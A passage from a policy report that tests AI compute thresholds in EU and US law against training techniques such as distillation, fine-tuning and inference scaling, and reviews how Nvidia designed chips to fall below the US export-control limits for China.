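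The evidence linking compute to capability comes from scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as developers train it with more computation. Erben and colleagues found that, across 231 language models, larger training runs were associated with better prediction of the next token. The link to practical ability is weaker. In the same study, compute gave some idea of average performance over many tasks but did not reliably predict performance on any one of them. This limits its use to lawmakers worried about a particular danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, because that danger depends on performance on one kind of task.

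Defenders also point out that some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Its smaller versions could hardly do arithmetic, and the ability emerged at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. If dangerous abilities emerge in the same way, it makes sense for a law to require testing before anyone has seen them. Some researchers reply that such jumps come from scoring that gives a model no credit for getting steadily closer to the right answer until it gets there. Even if the jumps are real, they don't show where to set a threshold, and GPT-3's arithmetic emerged at a fifth of the EU's lowest one.

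A developer's compute figure is harder to check than the defenders' list of advantages suggests. Erben and colleagues would require estimates based on both the hardware and the model's design, and would investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. They concede that finding undeclared training runs would probably require new legal powers or international agreements. Heim also co-wrote their study and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, so agreement among these works is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be.

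### How well does compute track risk?

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued against these laws in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), saying that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed number to be useful. Better data, better training methods and extra computation when a model answers can make it more capable without a larger training run. She showed that small recent models often beat much larger ones on a public leaderboard. For example, Falcon 180B, released in 2023, scored below Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, although the newer model used about a fifth of the compute by the formula above.

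She also objected that lawmakers had not explained why they chose 10^25 or 10^26. When she wrote, no released model was known to exceed 10^26, so experience could not show that danger begins there.

The usual reply is that efficiency helps the largest developers too. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given ability, a firm with a large budget can keep spending as much as before and get a better model. Erben and colleagues say the industry has mostly done this. Compute may then be a poor way to rank old models against new ones, but the largest training runs of any year still produce most of that year's strongest models.

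This answers Hooker only if the law is meant to find the strongest models of the day, as the EU's law is. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the European Commission says this level is not fixed. In a set of questions and answers, the Commission says the threshold is meant to single out the most advanced models as the state of the art changes. When a fixed number comes to cover ordinary models, the remedy is to raise it.

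California's law, by contrast, targets catastrophic risk, which it defines by results such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident. A model that could contribute to such an event does not become safer because stronger models exist, although society may develop better defences. If models below 10^26 operations acquire that ability, the remedy would be to lower the threshold. Hooker's objection is therefore much more serious for California than for the EU, even though both laws use compute thresholds.

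The growing role of training after pre-training is a problem for both laws. Erben and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model on this later training, to improve the model's reasoning. They say that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, and that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier. Both laws count the later stages in the total, but this does not restore the link if an operation spent on reasoning practice improves a model much more than one spent on pre-training.

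### How many models cross each line

Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of models, had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. It considers GPT-4, released in March 2023, the first. Far fewer had passed 10^26, among them xAI's Grok 3. Many of the compute figures are estimates, because most leading developers no longer publish their training compute. Both counts are probably much higher now, since the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024.

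Erben and colleagues thought the EU's threshold already covered too many models in 2025, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. They recommended raising it to 10^26 so the regulator could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They based this partly on how many models officials could examine properly, which does not measure how dangerous the remaining models are. The Commission can change the figure without a new act of Parliament, but had not done so in the July 2026 text.

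## Testing a compute threshold against known training methods

A compute threshold can cover too many models and still miss some that the legislature wanted to reach. In the EU, excess coverage is a growing problem. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months, and reported that the Commission had not committed to a new figure although experts and EU governments wanted one. Models that the threshold misses are harder to notice, because nobody has to notify the Commission of a model below it.

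A drafter can look for such models in advance by listing the ordinary techniques that improve a model without adding much to its counted compute. For each technique, the drafter can check whether the rule counts all the arithmetic it uses, and whether a counted operation still improves a model about as much as it did when the legislature chose the threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examined four techniques in this way in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. Pistillo, who was also the lead author of *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, wants thresholds to work. They wrote while the US executive order was still in force and before the Commission published its guidelines, so part of their account of the law is out of date. Their estimates of how much compute the techniques save are still a convenient starting point, though they warn that the underlying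 experiments were not designed to measure this.

| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated saving in training compute | Does the EU's 10^25 total include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains a finished model further | No single figure; 15% extra compute gives a measurable improvement | Yes |
| Reuse, including distillation | Trains a new model with the help of an old one | Up to about 10 times | In part: not the training of the old model |
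| Model expansion | Adds untrained parameters to a trained model and trains the result | 20 to 76% | Yes, including the original small model |
| Heavier inference | Lets the model do more arithmetic for each answer | About 100 times, for 100 to 1,000 times more arithmetic per answer | No |

### Fine-tuning

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 per cent of the compute needed for pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. When they wrote, Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone, and no regulator could follow them all. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore looked for a point at which fine-tuning amounts to retraining.

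They took this point to be the smallest amount of extra training that produces a measurable improvement. Under a well-known scaling law, a model's error in predicting text falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.15. The error varies by about 1 per cent by chance, so it has to fall by about 2 per cent before anyone can be confident that the model has improved. The compute needed for that is:

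0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

The developer must add 14.4 per cent to the original training compute, which they round up to 15.

The calculation assumes that an operation spent on fine-tuning improves a model about as much as one spent on pre-training. Reasoning training, in which a model practises working through problems step by step, has undermined that assumption. Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter give the example of R1-Zero, an experimental model by DeepSeek. Over 8,000 steps of this training, its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 10 to 71 per cent. The training took a fifth of the compute used to pre-train the base model.

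OpenAI's o1 may be an even stronger case. It scored 77 per cent on a set of difficult science questions on which GPT-4o had scored 48. Epoch estimates that the additional training took less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, which would fall below even the 15 per cent threshold. But OpenAI has not said how it built o1, and Epoch is guessing that it started from GPT-4o. The scores also reflect the longer time o1 spends reasoning before it answers.

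Even a rule that counts every one of these operations can miss a large gain in capability. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses another fifth of that amount to train it in reasoning. The total is 9.6 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold, although the model may have become far better at mathematics. A different firm doing the additional training would also stay below the one-third threshold for firms that modify other people's models.

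This gap may narrow without any change in the law. Epoch estimated in 2025 that the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon exceed pre-training compute in the leading models. Using that much compute for reasoning training raises a developer's total. The early gains took very little compute, and further gains are unlikely to take so little.

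### Reuse of an existing model

Pistillo and Villalobos group distillation with two related methods. In kickstarting, a trained agent is used to train a new one, which may eventually outperform it. Reincarnation uses what an earlier agent has learned to train the next one faster. Both come from reinforcement learning, where researchers have often trained agents from scratch for each experiment.

Their "up to about 10x" rests on experiments from 2018 to 2023, some of them on systems very unlike today's large models:

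- In 2018, a kickstarted agent matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps.
- In 2022, reincarnated agents needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match their predecessors, but only 2 to 5 times less to surpass them.
- TinyBERT, a small language model, was 7.5 times smaller than the model it learned from.
- In a 2023 study of distilled language models, the best ones needed 60 per cent less compute for the same performance, a saving of two and a half times.

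These figures measure different things. A model that is ten times smaller takes a tenth of the compute only if it trains on the same amount of text, and fewer training steps reduce compute proportionally only if each step still takes the same amount. Ten is best treated as a plausible upper figure for stress-testing a rule, and two or three may be closer to what a developer could count on.

The savings also leave out the compute used to train the older model, called the teacher. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide a compute budget between a teacher and its student. Distillation was more efficient than ordinary training if the teacher already existed or would serve many students, but only up to a level of compute that depended on the student's size. If a developer had to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training was generally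 better.

### A worked example

Suppose that training a model from scratch to have some ability takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the EU's threshold. If reusing a teacher model cuts this tenfold, training the student model takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose also that training the teacher took 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The same work then totals 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP under a rule that counts the teacher's training, which is above the threshold, but only 3 × 10^24 under a rule that leaves it out, which is below.

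The Commission leaves out the compute used to train the teacher but counts the compute the teacher uses to write private text for the student, which can be large. The formula in the previous section allows six operations per parameter for each training token, while writing a token takes two. If the teacher has ten times as many parameters as the student, it uses 20 operations to write a token for every six the student uses to learn from it. If the teacher wrote all of the student's training text and the student read it once, the writing would use another 10^25 FLOP.

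| What the rule includes | Total | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, with no teacher | 3 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The student's training and the teacher's training | 2.3 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The student's training only | 3 × 10^24 | No |
| The student's training and text written by the teacher | 1.3 × 10^25 | Yes |

The total, including the teacher's training, is 3.3 × 10^25, slightly more than training from scratch. This fits what Busbridge and colleagues found about teachers with a single student. With several students, the developer would spread the teacher's training compute across them and use less in total than training each from scratch.

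The last row describes an extreme case. The total falls below the threshold once the teacher generates less than 70 per cent of the text, and developers usually mix synthetic text with other material. According to Epoch, generating synthetic data took about a quarter of the pre-training budget for Microsoft's phi-4, which is known for its heavy use of such data. At that ratio, the total in the example would be no more than about 4 × 10^24. The Commission's rule on synthetic data would therefore put a student over the threshold if it learned almost entirely from a large private teacher, but not more typical students.

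Two details of the rule make the result less predictable. First, in the classic form of distillation, the student learns to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next word in existing text, so the teacher generates no synthetic text. The Commission's general rule seems to include this computation, since it contributes to the student's abilities, but the guidelines discuss only synthetic data. Second, the guidelines exclude publicly accessible synthetic text, because a developer may be unable to distinguish it from the rest of the web. This is a sensible response to a measurement problem, but it means that whether the same text counts depends on whether it is public.

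The same problem could arise under California's higher threshold if a student model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations matched a model that would have taken 3 × 10^26 operations to train.

Using a teacher this way is already common. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one called Behemoth. According to Epoch, the reason is an ordinary commercial one, since smaller models are faster and cheaper to run.

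### A teacher that never reaches the market

Leaving out the teacher would do less harm if the law always covered the teacher itself. Pistillo and Villalobos describe an "incognito" teacher that the law might not cover. A developer trains this teacher above the threshold, keeps it inside the company, and sells only a student that is below the threshold.

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A developer could argue that a model used only to train another is a development tool and is therefore excluded. The European Commission could reply that "before" refers to a stage on the way to release, so the exclusion does not cover a model that nobody intends to release. Even if that reading is right, the duties fall on providers that place a model on the market. The guidelines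 expect early notice from firms training a very large model "with a view to placing" it there, but a firm training an undisclosed teacher model would deny that it intends to do so.

The teacher would be harder to present as a mere development tool if the company also used it for other work, such as writing its software. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, cites research by Pistillo finding that the Act applies to AI systems used internally, with only narrow exceptions. But that research concerns AI systems, while the compute threshold applies to models, and Ansari considers the duties for internal use undeveloped in practice. No court has ruled on either point.

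Pistillo and Villalobos add that the arrangement works only if the authorities neither check reported compute thoroughly nor look for unreleased models. The findings on distillation also suggest that it is unattractive if done solely to avoid the law, since training a teacher and a single student would usually take more compute in total than training the student in the ordinary way. A company could more plausibly end up in the same legal position unintentionally, by training a large teacher for a whole family of products and then finding the teacher too expensive to sell.

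### Model expansion

Model expansion is a simpler case because the EU's rule counts all training compute. A developer trains a small model, adds new parameters and then trains the larger model, which learns faster because part of it already works. Because the larger model keeps the small model's parameters, the compute used to train the small model counts toward the larger model's total.

Pistillo and Villalobos collected examples of training compute savings of between 20 and 76 per cent. With a 20 per cent saving, an ability that would take up to 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch falls below the EU's threshold. With a 76 per cent saving, the limit rises to about 4.2 × 10^25. A more complete counting rule would not help, because the total already includes all the compute used. Developers can get more ability from the same amount of compute than they could when lawmakers chose the threshold.

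The upper end of the range deserves little weight because it comes from an image model, and the same method saved only 39 per cent on a small language model. Many of the other results also come from models with well under a billion parameters, hundreds of times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. A drafter could reasonably plan for a saving of about half, which Pistillo and Villalobos illustrate with a more recent experiment. The drafter could also reasonably expect expansion to matter less than distillation or reasoning training.

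### Arithmetic moved from training to use

A trained model can use extra compute to reason longer before it replies, or to produce many answers from which a checking program selects the best. In one mathematics test that Pistillo and Villalobos describe, making ten times as many attempts improved the results as much as using five times the training compute.

None of this arithmetic counts towards a training threshold. Ansari found no mention of it in the EU's Act, the revoked US order or the UK's emerging approach. But training a model to use extra thinking time does count, so developers cannot move all of the compute out of the total.

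Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more arithmetic per answer can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. For example, a model trained efficiently with 10^24 operations needs about 10^11 operations for each token it produces. If it used 10^14 instead, it might perform like a model trained with 10^26. Performance usually levels off after that, except in mathematics and programming, where 100,000 to a million times more arithmetic can replace a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold increase in training compute. Programs can often check answers in these fields, so generating a very large number of attempts is worthwhile.

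Cost limits how far a developer would rely on inference compute in place of training compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) presents a mathematical model that reproduces a pattern seen in experiments, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly the same number of points of accuracy. Each further point therefore takes more compute than the last. A developer also pays for training once but for inference every time somebody uses the model.

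In the illustration, training with 10^24 operations instead of 10^26 saves almost 10^26 operations. Generating answers then takes about 10^14 more operations per token, so the saving is gone after roughly a trillion tokens. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues mention billions of queries a day across the industry. Two billion answers a day, at 500 tokens each, would use up the saving in one day.

Moving computation from training to use is therefore a poor way to keep a mass-market product below a threshold, as Pistillo and Villalobos also suspect. But someone who needs only a few very good answers can afford it. The cost of serving millions of users is therefore no safeguard if lawmakers are worried about one person completing one dangerous task.

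In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi cites DeepSeek's R1, which was trained with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25. R1 matched the performance that OpenAI had reported for o1, one of the leading systems of a few months earlier. He treats this as a case of heavier inference making up for less training. It is at least as much a case of reasoning training, because R1 had to learn to use the additional inference time, and the two effects are hard to separate in a finished product.

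A legislature would find it difficult to count the compute used for inference. A developer can calculate the total for training when it releases a model, but the compute used to produce an answer depends on settings that the user or another company may choose later. One task given to an AI agent, a system that works through many steps by itself, can involve hundreds of calls to the model. Tools can also make a model more capable. Epoch notes that Claude Code, which gives Anthropic's model access to programming tools and databases, makes it much better at programming with no additional training.

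### Drift

All the techniques so far depend on what a developer chooses to do with a particular model. The compute needed for a given ability also keeps falling, and this drift affects a threshold even if no developer tries to get around it.

If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, an ability that takes C FLOP today takes C ÷ g^t after t years. At g = 3, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP when the legislature set the threshold takes about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates of g between 2 and 6, which would put the two-year figure between about 2.5 × 10^24 and 2.8 × 10^23.

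| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cost after two years of what first took 10^25 FLOP | Time until the cost falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10^24 | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |

The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the EU took almost two years after that to draw up detailed guidance and begin enforcement. At any of these rates, the threshold had lost much of its original meaning before the Commission could impose a fine.

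A drafter should not multiply these yearly gains by the compute saved through reuse, because some of the measured progress in efficiency comes from distillation and better synthetic data and would be counted twice. The estimates also concern general performance, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability might fall faster or slower.

The Commission does not count in a model's total any compute that improves the model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as experiments that lead to a more efficient training method. There is no sensible way to assign an experiment to one model when the whole field may benefit from it. Yet according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users.

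The same review says that abilities that first appear in the leading models are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. It bases this on the small lead those models have over open ones that run on a personal computer. If that is right, a threshold can delay an ability's spread or give a regulator advance notice of it, but a legislature that wants to keep the ability out of general circulation would need another measure.

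### GPT-5

OpenAI's GPT series used to illustrate the link between compute and ability. Each generation took about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training if the pattern had continued.

GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch considers the exact numbers uncertain but the direction very likely. GPT-5 still did better on many useful tasks, including programming and search. Epoch attributes this to reasoning methods developed around September 2024, which gave the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's hypothetical example, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to train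 further. With the new methods, the same overall performance could have been reached with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of further training.

The comparison covers only the final training run of each model. Epoch thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall once experiments are included. It also asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote data for it, the same problem as in the worked example. In this case, ability rose while the figure that a legal threshold uses fell, even though the company's total compute use was still growing.

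Epoch expected the fall in training compute to be temporary. OpenAI had scaled up a stage of training that was still small, but that stage would soon dominate the budget if OpenAI kept scaling it up. Epoch thought OpenAI would probably train GPT-6 with more compute than GPT-4.5, once it had more chips and more practice. A shortage of good training data could still prevent that. A threshold might therefore separate leading models from the rest badly for a year or two and then work again, but a regulator would have to manage in the meantime.

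In their joint article, Epoch and the DeepMind writers say that lawmakers could update the threshold from time to time if pre-training had only become more efficient. They think the problem is harder because developers keep adding new stages to training, and nobody has measured well how much each stage contributes or how the stages affect one another.

### Has any developer stayed below a line on purpose?

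In the tax cases earlier in this report, advisers designed companies around a legal definition and sold the design. No comparable case seems to be publicly documented for compute thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos describe what developers could do but name no developer that has done it to escape a legal duty.

There is usually a good commercial explanation when a developer uses one of these techniques. OpenAI was under pressure to release GPT-5 quickly, and Epoch believes it lacked the time, training data and experimental compute to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that OpenAI had probably been alarmed to find GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before the EU's duties for such models applied. Each of these decisions would make sense without compute thresholds,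 so they are better evidence of drift and ordinary engineering than of avoidance.

The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that developers are not avoiding the thresholds. The laws are so new that avoidance has had little time to become worthwhile, and it would be hard to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on figures reported by developers, and that none had an independent technical means of checking those figures or of telling whether a developer had used distillation or fine-tuning to get around a threshold. Training spread over many sites is also hard to police because all the operations count toward the threshold, but a regulator may have no way to add them up.

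Better evidence would resemble the survey of Massachusetts hospitals after the 2007 abortion ruling, in which researchers could ask each facility what it had changed and when. For AI, an unusual number of models just below a threshold would be suggestive, particularly if it appeared only after the duties began. But most leading developers no longer publish their training compute, and the 30 per cent margin the Commission allows would make such a pattern harder to detect. A company's internal record of a change of plan would be more convincing, but outsiders would rarely see it.

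Defenders of thresholds can also answer that the most important developers are too far above the threshold to get below it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at half their maximum speed, the hardware formula gives between about 1.5 × 10^26 and 7 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 15 to 70 times the EU's threshold. Even a tenfold saving would leave such a model above it. To escape the EU's duties, the developer would have to make its model much less capable, which would immediately benefit its competitors. A company whose next model will be close to the threshold has more reason to try, because a modest saving could keep the model below it.

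This answer is much stronger for the EU's threshold than for the 10^26 FLOP thresholds in California and New York. The same tenfold saving would bring GPT-4.5 below 10^26. Epoch also reports that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. If GPT-4 took no more than about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, those models were below 10^26 without anyone trying to keep them there.

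## Export limits on AI chips

Designing products to fall below a legal threshold is documented for chipmakers but not for model developers. Since October 2022 the United States has used published technical limits to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia, the largest American exporter of these chips, has sold versions that fell below those limits. The A800 and H800 met the first set. After officials revised the limits, Nvidia offered the H20, which Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes as specially designed to meet them. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, the revision was meant to stop companies from selling products engineered to fall just below the earlier thresholds.

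### The 2022 test

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, wanted to keep China from using advanced chips for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for any chip that met two conditions together:

1. Its processing performance was 4,800 or more. This score multiplies the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation.
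2. It could exchange 600 gigabytes of data per second or more with other chips, not counting its memory.

A chip scores 4,800 if it performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 600 trillion at 8 bits. The Bureau applied a presumption of denial to most licence applications for China.

The second condition presumably reflects how developers train large models. They divide the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results, so slow connections leave chips idle.

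The rule blocked some ways around the test. It covered a chip that was "programmable to have" the listed transfer speed, so a software limit that a customer could remove would not have exempted it. It also used the highest figures that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, which prevented manufacturers from advertising a chip as fast and declaring it as slow. But a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid the requirement by designing a chip that failed to meet one of them.

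Nvidia chose to reduce the transfer speed. Its A800 and H800 chips matched the processing performance of the A100 and H100 but exchanged data with other chips at less than 600 gigabytes per second. Customers in China therefore lost speed only when the chips had to communicate.

### The 2023 revision

The Bureau of Industry and Security published its revision, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, on 25 October 2023. The Bureau explained that some chips outside the 2022 limits "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". It therefore dropped the condition on transfer speed, so that a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence.

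The H800 shows the effect. It kept the H100's speed of about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its score was:

989 × 16 = 15,824

The H800's score is more than three times the limit. Under the 2022 test, the chip met the first condition but not the second, so it needed no licence. Under the 2023 test, its score alone means it needs one, whatever its transfer speed.

If the Bureau had dropped the second condition and changed nothing else, customers could have bought a larger number of less powerful chips. Four chips that each scored just under 4,800 would together have outperformed one H800. The Bureau therefore added a measure called performance density to prevent what it called "the workaround of simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". Performance density is roughly the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so a small chip that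 does a lot of arithmetic for its size has a high density even if its total score is modest.

For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the two measures combine as follows:

| Processing performance | No licence or notice | Exporter must notify the Bureau first | Licence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Any density | – | – |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | Density below 3.2 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
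| 2,400 to below 4,800 | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 4,800 or more | – | – | Any density |

An exporter in the third column had to wait up to 25 days while officials decided whether to object.

If a manufacturer cuts a chip's score to 4,700 and the chip measures 600 square millimetres, its density is 7.8 and it still needs a licence. To avoid both the licence and the notice at that score, the chip would have to measure more than 2,900 square millimetres, a square over five centimetres on each side. At a score of 2,390, about 750 square millimetres would be enough, so the table allowed a large chip with a score just below 2,400 to avoid both requirements.

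It also required no licence for very small chips, whatever their density. Ten chips that each score 1,590 add up to slightly more than one H800. The workaround is still possible, but the density measure raised the number of chips it needs from four to ten, which makes the system harder to connect and run.

The limits did not apply to chips, such as those for gaming, that scored less than 4,800 and were neither designed nor marketed for data centres. The Bureau added this exception so that the limits would not cover more and more consumer products as those products improved, a rare example of a drafter planning for technical progress. But the exception depends partly on how the seller markets the chip, and a buyer can still put a gaming chip in a data centre.

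### The H20 and memory bandwidth

Neither version of the test limited memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads data from its own memory. The 2022 rule expressly excluded memory from its measure of transfer speed. Memory bandwidth matters a great deal for inference because a chip has to read a model's parameters from memory each time the model produces a token, and the processor often has to wait for them. A chip with modest processing performance and fast memory can therefore be much better at running a model than at training one.

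Nvidia designed the H20 in this way. Its processing performance was low enough for the 2023 limits and its memory bandwidth remained high.

| Measure | Limit in 2022 | Limit in 2023 | A800 and H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing performance | 4,800 | 4,800, or from 1,600 depending on density | Above 4,800; about 15,800 for the H800 | Below 4,800 |
| Transfer speed between chips | 600 gigabytes per second | None | Below 600 | No longer relevant |
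| Performance density | None | 1.6, 3.2 or 5.92, depending on performance | Not needed to decide the case | Below the limit for its performance |
| Memory bandwidth | None | None | Not counted | High, but not counted |
| Result for China | Licence if a chip reaches both limits | Licence or notice if a chip reaches the limits | Free under the 2022 rule, licence under the 2023 rule | Free under the 2023 limits |

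The text of the 2023 rule helps to explain the omission. It describes China's aim as using advanced chips "in the development and deployment" of AI models, so the Bureau was worried from the start about running models as well as training them. But the heading above the new limits refers only to chips for AI training, and the limits measure what is useful for training.

In December 2024 the Bureau added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used with AI processors (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*). The H20 remained on sale to China until April 2025, when the Trump administration halted exports. Three months later, according to Becher, the administration reversed the decision and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments.

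### From limits to licences

In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips that scored less than 21,000 and had a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

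The test now included memory bandwidth, and its limits determined how officials would treat a licence application rather than whether an exporter needed a licence, as the earlier limits had. A chip with the H800's score would still need a licence, but it could now qualify for the more favourable review if its memory bandwidth was also low enough.

The Bureau attached conditions that a manufacturer could not meet by redesigning a chip. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use. Buyers had to screen their own customers, and a third party in the United States had to test the chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, defended the policy, saying export controls "should evolve with changes in technology".

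The strength of that defence depends on the target, as with compute thresholds. If the aim is to keep China a certain distance behind, the government can raise the limit as American chips improve. The H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's best by late 2026. If the aim is to keep chips out of weapons design, a chip that was useful for this in 2023 still is. The 2022 rule put most weight on military uses, while the January 2026 rule emphasised American technological superiority.

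US approvals were a poor guide to how many chips reached China. The administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Reuters. Yet Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been only "minimal exports" of H200s (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China was restricting imports to encourage the use of domestic processors. In August, China approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, on terms that kept most of each company's allowance outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

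Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter ending in October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

### Renting the chips instead

A Chinese company could also avoid the limits by renting computing power from a data centre in a country such as Singapore. Export law applied when someone shipped an item, and the restricted chip never went to China. The Bureau had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the user no hardware, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this guidance and notes that cloud companies widely relied on it.

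In November 2026 the Bureau released a rule on remote access. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that restricted chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give companies based in China or certain other countries access to a combined score of more than 12 million. The count includes linked data centres that share work, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad if the operator later starts providing such access.

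This rule measures the computing power a customer can use, so a customer cannot avoid it by splitting that power among smaller chips or linked buildings. But it covers only chips that already fall under the earlier limits, so it would apparently not apply to a data centre filled with chips designed to stay below them.

A customer could still complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, while staying under the combined limit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates 12 million with about 750 H100 or H200 chips. At half their maximum speed, 750 H100s would take a little over ten months to reach the threshold.

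WilmerHale also questions whether the Bureau had the power to make this rule. The Bureau had supported a bill on remote access, apparently because it thought the existing statute did not go far enough. If a court reads the statute the same way, the rule exceeds the Bureau's power and only Congress can close the gap.

### Compliance or failure?

Nvidia's position has a solid legal basis. The government published exact limits so that exporters would know what they could sell, and in 2023 it repeated that it did not want to interfere unduly with trade. A company that sells a chip below the limit is doing what the rule allows. In November 2026 Nvidia was still relying on the government to set the limits. Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026) reports its view that the authorities should decide which chips may go to restricted countries,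 and how many. Smuggling, by contrast, is evasion, and Reuters describes charges that US prosecutors brought in March 2026 over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China.

None of this shows that the limits worked. The Bureau's statement about "nearly comparable" training ability is strong evidence that the 2022 test failed, since the agency had little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own rule. But the statement is based on the Bureau's own assessment, and outsiders cannot easily check how much training speed the A800 and H800 had lost.

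The 2023 test worked better, because Nvidia had to give the H20 less than a third of the H800's processing performance to stay below it. That is a real disadvantage for anyone training a large model. The test failed mainly to restrict inference, and even that is a failure only if the government wanted to keep chips like the H20 out of China. The government changed its position on this twice in 2025.

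The revisions were slow compared with the work of designing around them:

| Gap | First date | Government's response | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast chips with slower connections | Limits took effect in October 2022 | New limits took effect on 17 November 2023 | About 13 months |
| Chips with fast memory | New limits took effect in November 2023 | Halt to H20 exports in April 2025, reversed three months later | About 17 months |
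| Renting chips abroad | Bureau raised the problem in October 2023 | Rule on remote access in November 2026 | About three years |

These periods are counted from the rule or the warning, so Nvidia's chips were on the market for only part of the first two. Still, a revised limit does not bring back chips already exported. When companies complained about how quickly the 2022 rule took effect, the Bureau replied that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment.

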